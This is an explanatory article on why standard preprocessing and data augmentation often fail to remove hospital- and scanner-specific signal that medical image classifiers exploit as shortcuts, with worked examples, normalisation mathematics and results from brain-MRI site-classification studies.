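# Why image preprocessing and data augmentation may not remove shortcut learning in clinical models

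## How a clinical model comes to recognise the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of what the model should detect. In medical imaging, that feature is often where the image was taken. Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients, and those differences leave traces in the image. If one hospital treats many more sick people than another, a model can score well by recognising which hospital an image came from, then fail at a hospital where that correlation doesn't hold. Developers routinely crop, align and rescale images before training and alter them at random during training, and they often assume that this removes the traces. Researchers have tested this assumption on brain scans, X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides.

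### How a classifier learns from images

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a disease is. Most current classifiers are neural networks. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a network is built. Most of it consists of layers of arithmetic that condense the image into a list of numbers called features. DenseNet-121, a network common in X-ray research, produces 1,024 of them. A final prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight and combines the results into the score. To train the network, a developer feeds it thousands of images with known diagnoses, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights in all the layers to bring the scores closer to the diagnoses.

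That procedure does not specify which features the network should learn. A shadow on the lung helps to lower the error, and so does a letter in the corner of the film if it appears mostly on sick patients' films. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. Its smallest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their position instead of their shape.

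Developers can easily miss that a clinical model has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. They usually test the model on held-back images drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, so any link between hospital and disease in the training data is also in the test data. A model that relies on this link therefore does well on the test. An overfitted model does badly, because it has memorised chance details of its training images that the held-back images don't share.

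### Where site signal comes from

Site signal is anything in an image that reveals where it was made or on what equipment, including differences in the patients each place scans. For brain MRI and CT, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Image harmonization*, list several physical sources: scanner make, magnet strength, acquisition protocol, drift over time and small hardware faults. They note that differences remain even when every site in a study uses the same make and protocol. They also report that statistical tests and learning algorithms both detect these technical differences far more easily than biological ones.

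Software also introduces differences between hospitals' images. A CT scanner records raw measurements, and a program turns them into a picture according to settings for slice thickness, pixel grid and sharpness. *Impact of CT acquisition settings on the stability of radiomic features* describes nine image sets reconstructed from the same raw chest data, taken from a single scanner, that differed only in such settings. Two hospitals with identical scanners could therefore still produce images that a network can tell apart if their settings differ.

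In pathology, the colour of an image depends on the laboratory's stain. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows pinkish samples from one hospital and purplish samples from another in Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images for detecting the spread of breast cancer. Staff also leave marks that appear in images. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from earlier work, including ink circles and rulers around suspicious moles and measuring calipers on ultrasound images.

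A model may also recognise a hospital by its patients. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, pooled brain scans of people with and without Parkinson's disease from 41 sites. One of the contributing studies had recruited newly diagnosed patients, while another had recruited patients at all stages of the disease. Brains from the two studies may differ because the patients differ, and correcting for the scanner would not remove that difference.

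### Why the hospital is worth knowing

The usual measure of a classifier is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the model tends to give higher scores to patients without the disease.

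Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 30% of patients at A have the disease, compared with 5% at B. A model receives only the hospital's name and gives every patient at A the higher score. Hospital A has 300 of the 350 sick patients (0.857) and 700 of the 1,650 healthy patients (0.424). If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random, the sick patient scores higher 49% of the time, the healthy patient scores higher 6% of the time, and they tie 45% of the time. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUC of about 0.72, which equals 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.424)/2. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, and the pooled AUC hides the model's lack of medical skill.

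Disease rates can differ so much between hospitals in a real collection that the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis fairly well. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking chest X-rays purely by hospital. The risk is greatest in public datasets that developers assemble from several sources, because one source may supply nearly all of one class. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pooled brain-tumour collection in which almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source. If few tumour images come from that source, a model could classify most of the collection correctly by recognising the source instead of the tumour.

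A trained network combines the image with the hospital it came from. Kina and Petersen (2026) explain in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that about 60% of the patients it scores at 0.6 should be ill. If the model can tell two groups of images apart, it must build each group's prevalence into its scores to be calibrated within both.

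Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. At hospital A, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image are 3 to 7, and the shadow raises them to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. At hospital B, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the shadow raises them to 4 to 19, or 17%. A model that gives patients with the shadow these two scores is correct at both hospitals. But at a third hospital, where the images resemble A's and only 5% of patients are ill, the model still gives 63%, more than three times the true figure of 17%.

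Site signal carries real information about the labels, so training a model for accuracy on pooled data will reward the model for using it.

### The usual pipeline and the belief behind it

Preprocessing means the fixed steps that developers apply to every image before a model receives it. X-rays may need little more than resizing. Brain MRI scans go through more steps, and the sequence Souza and colleagues used is typical. They removed the skull from each scan, resampled every scan to the same one-millimetre grid and corrected the gradual changes in brightness that an MRI scanner produces across an image. They then aligned each brain to a standard atlas and cropped the empty background. For one version of the data they added histogram matching, which adjusts each scan's distribution of brightness values to resemble that of a reference scan. Histogram matching is a form of normalisation, the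 part of preprocessing that puts pixel intensities on a common scale. Data augmentation happens during training, when the software randomly rotates images, shifts them or changes their contrast so that the model learns to ignore such changes.

Each preprocessing step has its own purpose, but many developers also expect the steps together to make images from different hospitals interchangeable. *Ten quick tips for computational analysis of medical images* describes histogram matching as one of the simplest ways to give scans from several sites a similar appearance, though it warns that site differences sometimes persist. The approach in *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* is more cautious. It aligns images to a common space to reduce differences in resolution, then applies a separate harmonisation method designed specifically to remove differences between scanners.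 This caution is warranted because, as Hu and colleagues explain, normalisation evens out differences between individual images without accounting for which site each came from, so it reduces site differences only where they happen to coincide with those individual differences.

Preprocessing and augmentation do sometimes remove a shortcut. Lin and colleagues studied a network that outlines skin lesions. The lesion was nearly always in the middle of the training photographs, so the network had learned to treat anything near the border as background. Training on randomly chosen quarters of the photographs fixed this. Cropping worked because the researchers knew that the cue was the lesion's position, and cropping broke the link between position and label. The signal that identifies a hospital is seldom a single known cue.

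### Is the cue present, does the model use it, and does that do harm?

Arguments about shortcuts go wrong most often by answering one of these questions with evidence for another.

To find out whether images contain site signal, researchers train a site classifier, a model whose only task is to name the source of an image. If it does better than chance on held-back images, the signal is present. With ten equally large sites, chance accuracy is 10%. Souza and colleagues checked their method by shuffling their scans into ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%. When sites differ in size, a model can score well by always naming the largest one. If 95% of the images come from one of two sites, this gives 95% accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers for each site, which gives 50% in this example.

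A probe tests whether a model's features contain a particular piece of information, such as which hospital an image came from. The researcher freezes the network, discards its prediction layer and trains a simple new classifier to predict the hospital from the features. The method suits foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on many images and reuse for other tasks, often without changing their weights. A successful probe shows that the features contain the hospital, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. Glocker and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts objects by colour. Its features may also separate the shapes perfectly, even though its prediction layer combines them in a way that makes shape irrelevant to the answer. They also compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result rules out that the model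 uses the information, but a positive result doesn't establish that it does. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to scanners and hospitals.

To show that a diagnostic model uses a cue, researchers have to test the model's own behaviour. One approach is to train it on a confounded dataset, where the cue is deliberately linked to the disease, and then test it on images where the link is reversed. Kina and Petersen did this with chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In their training images, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with one quarter of the other patients. Their standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test cases that followed this pattern. On cases that broke it (collapsed lungs without a drain and drains without a collapsed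 lung), the AUC was 0.226, which means that the network usually gave patients with a collapsed lung a lower score for the condition than patients without one.

Such an experiment shows how a model behaves when a shortcut cue strongly predicts the label, though the correlation may be weaker in ordinary data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how closely the cue correlated with the label in the training data.

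A more direct test is to change the cue, leave the anatomy alone and see whether the output changes. When Lin and colleagues digitally erased the calipers and text from fetal ultrasound images, the network outlined the organs less accurately. Its score for the fetal head fell from 77 to 71, where 100 is perfect overlap with an expert's outline. Erasing the marks might itself have damaged the images, but the researchers also had video of sonographers adding the marks to a frozen frame. The network's outlines shifted there too, although the underlying image had not changed.

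Because nobody can cleanly remove a hospital's traces from an X-ray, researchers can instead choose test patients so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they picked comparison patients who resembled the fracture patients in age, sex, symptoms and similar respects, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the department and other details of how the hospital had handled the case, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A different group's fracture model had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching. That test matched on fewer variables, so it was a weaker check, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every model relies on every available cue.

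An external test, which evaluates a model on images from a hospital, scanner or dataset that played no part in training, can show whether any of this does harm elsewhere. These tests are still uncommon. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging also neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*.

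Poor performance at a new hospital is not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut. The new hospital may have harder cases, different labelling habits or a different disease prevalence. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes that a change in prevalence alone moves the right cut-off between "ill" and "healthy", even for a model whose features contain no information about the scanner.

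A good external result can also mislead, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. A model that had learned to detect the drain might therefore pass tests at one new hospital after another, as Zech and colleagues warn, and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who has no drain yet.

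## What each standard step can and cannot remove

Each preprocessing step reverses one kind of change that a scanner makes to an image. The site signal that remains comes from the changes that no step reverses.

### A simple model of an image

Let a(r) be the brightness that a perfect machine would record at position r in a patient's body. A real machine at a particular hospital stores something else:

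y(r) = g · f(r) · (h ∗ a)(T(r)) + o + n(r)

Here T is the geometry, which covers the patient's position, the image's orientation and the pixel size. The blur h spreads each point over its neighbours. The field f is a slow change in brightness across the image, g is an overall gain, o is an offset the machine adds to every pixel, and n is random noise. Any of these six can differ between hospitals and so become site signal.

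*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) builds artificial brain scans from similar ingredients, but also draws a separate random brightness for every tissue. This extra variation is necessary for real MRI because scanner settings also change the contrast between tissues, as *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose fluid, grey matter and white matter have brightness 20, 60 and 100 at one hospital, and 20, 70 and 100 at another. A gain and an offset can match two of the tissues across the hospitals, but the third will still differ.

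### Z-scores and min-max scaling

Z-scoring subtracts an image's mean brightness μ from every pixel and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (y − μ) / σ

Z-scoring exactly cancels differences in gain and offset. If a second hospital's machine multiplies every pixel value y by g and adds o, the mean changes from μ to gμ + o and the standard deviation from σ to gσ. The new z-score is (gy + o − gμ − o) / gσ, which equals the original, (y − μ) / σ. Blur, geometry, the brightness field and the noise pattern all remain. *Intensity Normalization Techniques and Their Effect on the Robustness and Predictive Power* (2024) points out that z-scoring leaves the contrast within the image unchanged because it is a linear transformation.

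The result also depends on which pixels supply the mean and standard deviation. That comparison, on breast MRI, included calculating them from the whole image, the breast alone and the lesion alone. For brain scans, Reinhold, Dewey and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Intensity Normalization on MR Image Synthesis*, used only the pixels inside the brain. If developers use the whole image, a hospital whose scans include more empty air gets a different mean and standard deviation, so its tissue gets different values even if the scanners are identical.

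When sites differ in noise, z-scoring can make them differ in tissue contrast too. Suppose the anatomy in two scans varies with a standard deviation of 100, but the noise has a standard deviation of 20 at one hospital and 60 at the other. The total standard deviations are √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102 and √(100² + 60²) ≈ 117. The contrast between tissues was the same in both scans, but after each scan is divided by its total standard deviation, it is about 13% lower in the noisier one.

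Min-max scaling stretches each image to run from 0 to 1:

m = (y − min) / (max − min)

Min-max scaling cancels gain and offset exactly, but only two pixels, the darkest and the brightest, set the scale. In an X-ray whose tissue runs from 0 to 800, the brightest tissue maps to 1 and tissue at 400 maps to 0.5. If the film also shows a metal marker with a brightness of 1600, those values fall to 0.5 and 0.25. The marker halves the scaled brightness of all the tissue, so a network could detect the marker from a patch of lung on the other side of the image.

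Cropping out a bright marker keeps it from dimming the tissue only if the cropping happens before scaling. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that scales each mammogram by its own minimum and maximum and then masks out labels and markers. In that order, any label brighter than the breast would dim the tissue before the mask removed the label.

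A common remedy is to clip each image at its 1st and 99th percentiles before scaling. A bright marker that covers 0.5% of the pixels then has little effect on the tissue's brightness, because the 99th percentile still falls within the tissue. If the marker covers 2%, the 99th percentile falls within the marker, and scaling halves the tissue's brightness, as it would without clipping.

### Histogram matching and local contrast equalisation

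Histogram matching works by rank. Let F(y) be the share of an image's pixels with brightness y or lower, and let F_ref be the same function for the reference. Each pixel receives the reference value of the same rank:

y′ = F_ref⁻¹(F(y))

The common version, which Reinhold and colleagues describe, finds the brightness of each training image at the 1st and 99th percentiles and at every tenth percentile between them. It averages each of these landmarks across the images to get a standard scale, then maps every image onto that scale with straight lines between the landmarks.

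Full histogram matching uses only the rank order of the pixels, so it removes the effect of any brightness curve that preserves that order, including the grey-matter difference that adjusting gain and offset could not fix. The landmark version removes the effects of gain and offset exactly and those of other such curves approximately.

Histogram matching works this well only if both patients have the same proportions of each tissue. Suppose fluid fills 10% of the reference brain but 20% of a patient's brain, because the patient's has shrunk. Full matching forces the reference's proportions on the patient's scan, so half of the fluid receives the brightness of grey matter. This partly hides the shrinkage, which is a sign of dementia. *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation* (Mills, Conaghan and Relton, 2026) notes that researchers have long worried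 that histogram matching removes biological information in this way. An alternative called WhiteStripe avoids much of the problem by computing the z-score from a narrow band of brightness around normal white matter, but it needs a tissue that can serve as a standard, and the knee has no established one.

Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel with its rank, F(y), which spreads the brightness values evenly. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) does this separately in small regions. In the experiment by Mills and colleagues, each region was a tenth of the image's size in every dimension. CLAHE also caps how many pixels may count towards any one brightness, which limits how far it can stretch the contrast. If the software first scales each image to its own range, gain and offset cancel exactly. A brightness field that varies slowly across the image nearly cancels too,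 because it hardly changes within one region.

CLAHE does not remove differences in blur or geometry, and it can make noise more prominent. In a region of uniform tissue, most of the variation is noise, so equalising the region amplifies that noise. CLAHE's contrast limit reduces this effect but does not eliminate it, so a difference in noise between two hospitals may become easier to detect.

All these normalisation methods are useful. Reinhold and colleagues trained a network to convert one type of brain MRI into another, using scans of healthy people from a single scanner. The network failed on some scans without normalisation, but worked with any of the seven methods they tried. Performing well at a new hospital is harder. Mills and colleagues trained networks to outline the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, using seven normalisation methods. The average overlap with an expert's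 outline was about 89 out of 100 for every method on scans from the training collection, but between 78.3 and 79.1 on scans from another collection. Histogram matching made the brightness distributions of the two collections more alike than z-scoring did, but the networks that used it did not produce significantly better outlines.

The ten-point drop may have several causes, since the scanning protocols, patients and annotators all differed between the two collections. But the choice of normalisation explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores on the second collection.

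### Bias-field correction, resampling and registration

MRI researchers call the slow change in brightness a bias field. *DeepN4* writes the recorded image as the true image times the field, so that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log y(r) = log u(r) + log f(r)

The standard correction algorithm, N4, estimates log f in rounds. In each round, as *Brain MR Image Enhancement for Tumor Segmentation Using 3D U-Net* describes, the algorithm estimates what the log brightness would be without the field, smooths the difference between that and the current image, and subtracts the result. These corrections add up to the estimate of log f. *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer’s Detection in MRI* explains that the software then divides the original image by the estimated field, and that without this step a model might exploit the brightness gradients instead of learning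 the anatomy.

If the estimate is right, the field cancels from the anatomy. But N4 has only the product to work with, so it can mistake a gradual change in the tissue for part of the field. It also leaves a trace in the noise. The scanner's noise adds to the image after the field has acted, so division gives

(u · f + n) / f = u + n / f

Where the bias field had halved the brightness, the correction restores the tissue's brightness but also doubles the noise, so the noise level still varies across the image in the pattern of the field.

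Resampling puts every image on the same pixel grid. Registration finds the shift, rotation and stretch that line an image up with a template, then resamples the image. These steps reverse the geometry T. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* advises correcting the bias field first, because registration relies on the same tissue having similar brightness in both images.

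New grid points seldom coincide with old ones, so the software must interpolate, which means computing each new pixel from several old ones. *The utility of multi-stack alignment and 3D longitudinal image registration* describes interpolation as a low-pass filter, in other words a blur. Consider a row of pixels and a new grid that lies a fraction t of a pixel to the right. Linear interpolation gives each new pixel the value (1 − t) times its left neighbour plus t times its right neighbour. Adjacent new pixels now share an old pixel. If the original noise was independent from pixel to pixel, the correlation between neighbours becomes

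t(1 − t) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

Shifting an image by half a pixel gives a noise correlation of 0.5, and a quarter-pixel shift gives 0.3. *Denoising High-Field Multi-Dimensional MRI With Local Complex PCA* found that such correlated noise severely disrupted one method of estimating noise.

Resampling scans from two hospitals that use different pixel sizes to the same grid can leave them with different amounts of blur. If one hospital's images already match the target grid in pixel size and position, resampling leaves them unchanged but smooths the other hospital's. Registration can have a similar effect. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) found that closer alignment raised a site classifier's accuracy, possibly because of interpolation.

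### Two hospitals with identical histograms

In a simple example, two hospitals have images that contain only noise. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has been z-scored to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise follows the same bell curve at both hospitals, so their histograms differ only by chance, and histogram matching has no systematic difference to correct. The only difference is that horizontally adjacent pixels are uncorrelated at hospital A and have a correlation of 0.3 at hospital B, as they would after a quarter-pixel shift.

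A program can identify the hospital by multiplying each pixel by its right-hand neighbour and averaging the products. An image has 64 × 63 = 4,032 such pairs, so the average has a standard error of about 1/√4,032, or 0.016. The expected values for the two hospitals, 0 and 0.3, are about 19 standard errors apart, so a cut-off at 0.15 would almost never misidentify the hospital. A convolutional network could learn this calculation easily, because its first layers combine neighbouring pixels.

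Common augmentations do not remove this difference between hospitals. Flipping an image left to right keeps the same pairs of neighbouring pixels, and adding a constant to every pixel or multiplying every pixel by a positive constant leaves their correlation unchanged. Random blur can raise the correlation at hospital A to 0.3, so that a blurred image from A resembles an unblurred one from B. But the same blur would raise B's correlation to about 0.51, and an image with a correlation near zero must still come from A, so blur hides the difference in only some images.

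*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) notes that automatic exposure control and the choice of reconstruction filter change the noise in CT images, and that a network could use the resulting change in texture as a shortcut.

Measurements taken from images can carry a similar signal. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, studied the thickness of 62 regions of the cortex in 505 people. They first adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis so that differences in these could not help identify the scanner. A classifier then recognised scans from one manufacturer's machines with an AUC of 0.89. ComBat, a harmonisation method that matches the mean and spread of each measurement across sites, reduced this to 0.66. Also matching how the measurements vary together reduced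 it to 0.46, about the level of guessing. The AUC for recognising Alzheimer's disease rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79, so in this case removing the scanner signal did not reduce diagnostic accuracy.

### How much random change hides a difference

Unlike normalisation, augmentation leaves a site difference in the images that the model will meet in use.

*When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides the usual augmentations into three groups. Changes to image quality include blurring, sharpening and adding noise. Changes to appearance include shifting brightness by a random constant and altering contrast by raising each pixel to a random power between 0.5 and 4.5. Spatial changes include rotating the image by up to 20 degrees, scaling it by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, and bending it slightly. The software applies each change with a set probability,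 at a strength drawn from a set range.

The range of the random brightness factor determines how much of a site difference the augmentation hides. Suppose the gain is 1.0 at hospital A and 1.2 at hospital B, and a network can estimate it from tissue that has the same true brightness in everyone. During training, each image is multiplied by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, with every value equally likely. The gains then range from 0.90 to 1.10 at A and from 1.08 to 1.32 at B, so they overlap only between 1.08 and 1.10.

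The best rule is to answer A for gains up to 1.10 and B for gains above it, because A's gains are more densely packed within the overlap. This rule misclassifies only images from B that fall in the overlap, and an image from B falls there with probability 0.02/0.24 = 0.083. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, the overall error rate is half of that, 4.2%, so gain alone still identifies the hospital with about 96% accuracy.

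With random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, the gains run from 0.70 to 1.30 at A and from 0.84 to 1.56 at B. These ranges now overlap by 0.46, and the overlap contains 0.46/0.72 = 64% of B's images. Half of that is 32%, so accuracy falls to 68%. Factors between 0.5 and 1.5 would still leave accuracy at 62.5%.

These figures describe the altered training images. Throughout the overlap, the odds favour A by the same 1.2 to 1. With the ±30% range, the unaltered gains of 1.0 and 1.2 both fall inside the overlap, so a model that had learned these odds would treat the two hospitals' ordinary images alike. With the ±10% range, both gains fall outside the overlap, and the model would identify both hospitals correctly. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used the narrower range for contrast, from 0.90 to 1.10. Even the ±30% range would not hide the effect of the metal marker that halved the tissue's brightness,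 because the gains would run from 0.35 to 0.65 with the marker and from 0.70 to 1.30 without it.

Z-scoring would have cancelled the gain difference completely. Augmentation is more useful for differences that normalisation does not remove, such as blur. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on small collections and tested them on others, the average overlap with expert outlines was 50 out of 100 with random cropping alone. No single augmentation raised it above 64, but all nine together raised it to 80. With a larger training set of 465 scans from many hospitals, the improvement was much smaller, from 87.5 to 89.6. These networks outlined organs, and their training data contained no link between hospital and diagnosis that they could have used as a shortcut.

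Wide augmentation ranges can also harm performance. A blur strong enough to hide a scanner's sharpness might also erase a hairline fracture. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) applied a similar stack of augmentations to spinal cord scans. At the default settings, the images deteriorated, boundaries became too smooth and the network did worse at new sites. Tuning the settings led to a modest improvement instead, but the right type and strength of augmentation are hard to choose in advance.

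### What processing does to information about the site

A general rule covers all these steps. Let S be the site, X the original image and Z the processed image. If every site's images go through the same processing, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about its site. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) sums it up by saying that processing cannot create information out of thin air. The reason is simple. Anyone who has a good site classifier for processed images can use it on original images by processing them first. The best classifier for the originals must therefore be at least as good. Random augmentation obeys the same rule, provided the random choices do not depend on the site.

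The inequality allows processing to remove site signal, but complete removal requires a strict condition. For two equally common sites, the best possible accuracy of a site classifier is

½ (1 + D)

where D is the total variation distance. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the gain example, D is one minus the share of B's images that fall in the overlap. Accuracy falls to 50% only when D is zero, which means that the processed images from the two sites have exactly the same distribution. Equal means, equal variances and even equal histograms are not enough, as the two hospitals with noise images showed.

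The inequality also concerns the best possible classifier, but real networks have limited data and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure of the information that a limited learner can use. Computation can increase this usable information, so preprocessing can make an existing cue easier to find.

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on whole-head scans and on the same scans with the skull removed by software. Removing the skull could not have added information about the disease, yet average accuracy rose from 71% to 82%. It was also 82% when the researchers reduced the skull-free scans to pure black and white, which destroyed most of the detail inside the brain. They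 concluded that the network relied on the brain's outline, which skull removal had made prominent, and called this a shortcut. Their evidence for reliance on the outline is good, but it is less clear that this is a shortcut, because a shrunken outline can be a real sign of the disease.

For the same reason, a site classifier's failure is weak evidence that site information has been removed. Chen and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.46, which shows that their type of classifier could no longer recognise the manufacturer from those 62 measurements. Another classifier might still succeed, especially with the full images.

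The rule fails if the processing differs by site. Suppose two hospitals produce images with identical distributions, but one removes skulls with a program that cuts close to the brain and the other with a program that leaves a margin. The edge of the brain now identifies the hospital, although the original images did not. Matching each hospital's scans to a different reference image has a similar effect. Developers who use public datasets preprocessed by other groups may import such cues without knowing it.

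### When removing the site also removes the disease

Even perfect removal of site signal can do harm, because some of that signal comes from differences between the sites' patients. If one hospital treats more sick people, its images will contain more signs of disease, and those signs help to identify the hospital. A method that makes the two hospitals' images indistinguishable must remove real signs of disease or add false ones. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns of this risk in harmonisation, and Phuntsho and colleagues caution that forcing a model to ignore such differences may remove a real shortcut, suppress a legitimate medical effect, or both.

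Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on the error of a model whose answers are independent of the hospital when disease rates differ. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease at one hospital and 5% at another. If the model's yes-or-no answers are independent of the hospital, it must call the same share of patients, q, ill at both. Its error rate is then at least |q − 0.30| at the first hospital and at least |q − 0.05| at the second. For any q, the two error rates add up to at least 0.25, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 12.5% or more. A perfect detector would call 30% of patients ill at the first hospital and 5% at the second, so its answers would carry information about the hospital.

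Developers can instead choose a goal that sacrifices less accuracy: making the model behave the same way at both hospitals among patients with the disease, and separately among those without it. A perfect detector meets this goal. An imperfect one can too, but Zhao and Gordon cite an earlier proof that its results cannot then mean the same thing at both hospitals. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. At the first, 27% of all patients are true positives and 7% are false positives, so a positive result is right 79% of the time. At the second, 4.5% are true positives and 9.5% are false positives, so a positive result is right only 32% of the time.

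## Brain MRI after standard preprocessing

In two experiments published in 2019 and 2023, researchers put brain MRI scans through every step of the standard preprocessing pipeline and then trained a classifier to identify each scan's source. Newer studies have tried stronger harmonisation and examined whether disease classifiers use the source signal that remains.

### Two studies with similar protocols

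In 2019, Glocker and colleagues chose two sets of brain scans that were more closely matched than pooled data usually are, so site signal should have been weak. They took 296 scans from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, and 296 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They matched the two groups by age, and each included 146 women. Neither study had recruited people for a particular brain disease. Both used Siemens scanners with the same magnet strength, the same type of head coil and one-millimetre resolution, but the scanner models and some timing settings differed.

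The team removed the skull, corrected the bias field, aligned each brain to a standard template and z-scored the brightness within the brain, which they call whitening. They tried both rigid alignment, which only shifts and rotates a brain, and affine alignment, which also stretches it so that all the brains end up about the same size. They then trained a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Guessing would have given 50%.

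The random forest identified the correct study for 96.96% of the 592 scans after rigid alignment (18 errors) and 98.82% after affine alignment (7 errors). The example scans from the two studies show no obvious visible difference. Replacing z-scoring with percentile matching or histogram matching gave similar results.

They also tried replacing the brightness values with maps of anatomy, which segmentation software makes by estimating the probability that each point in a scan is grey matter. With maps from the program SPM12, the classifier was right 80.24% of the time after rigid alignment and 96.62% of the time after non-linear alignment, which also bends each brain locally to fit the template. With maps from another program, FSL-FAST, it was right 93.24% of the time after rigid alignment.

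Such a map can still reflect which scanner was used, because the software uses brightness to locate the edge of the grey matter. If one scanner gives less contrast between grey and white matter, the software may shift that boundary in the same direction for everyone scanned on it.

Closer alignment raised accuracy both times. The effect was small for the brightness images, but for the SPM12 maps the number of mistakes fell from 117 to 20. Glocker and colleagues suggested that interpolation might be responsible but did not test this. Another plausible explanation is that, if the classifier compares values at fixed positions, poor alignment places the same position in the cortex of one person and in fluid in another. Closer alignment removes this variation, which can hide a small but consistent difference between scanners.

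Newer evidence shows that scanner traces survive alignment. In *The K-Space Signature*, Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) aligned 1,200 scans from six scanner models to a standard template and measured how much fine and coarse detail each scan contained. They then subtracted the average across all scans and compared the remaining patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.97 between two General Electric (GE) models, 0.96 between two Siemens models and 0.71 between two Philips models. The patterns also persisted under different interpolation methods, but this does not settle whether interpolation adds its own signal.

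### When sex and study coincide

Glocker and colleagues then used the random forest to tell men's scans from women's, and varied which study the men and women came from.

| Scans used | Accuracy, rigid alignment | Accuracy, affine alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched for age and sex | 82.60% | 79.73% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.42% | 77.70% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.46% | 81.08% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.59% | 98.99% |
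| Sexes split 80/20 in Cam-CAN and 20/80 in UK Biobank | 85.87% | 84.78% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.42% | 73.65% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.04% | 62.16% |

With affine alignment, accuracy in predicting sex was 79.73% on the matched data and 98.99% when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other. Male and female brains were no easier to tell apart in the second case, so the additional 19 points must have come from differences between the studies. This is evidence that a classifier uses those differences, and not only that they are present in the scans.

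This is an extreme case, however, because when sex and study coincide perfectly, the training data contain nothing to indicate which of the two the classifier should learn. The 80/20 split is closer to what developers get when they pool real collections, and with that split the gain over matched data was only three to five points.

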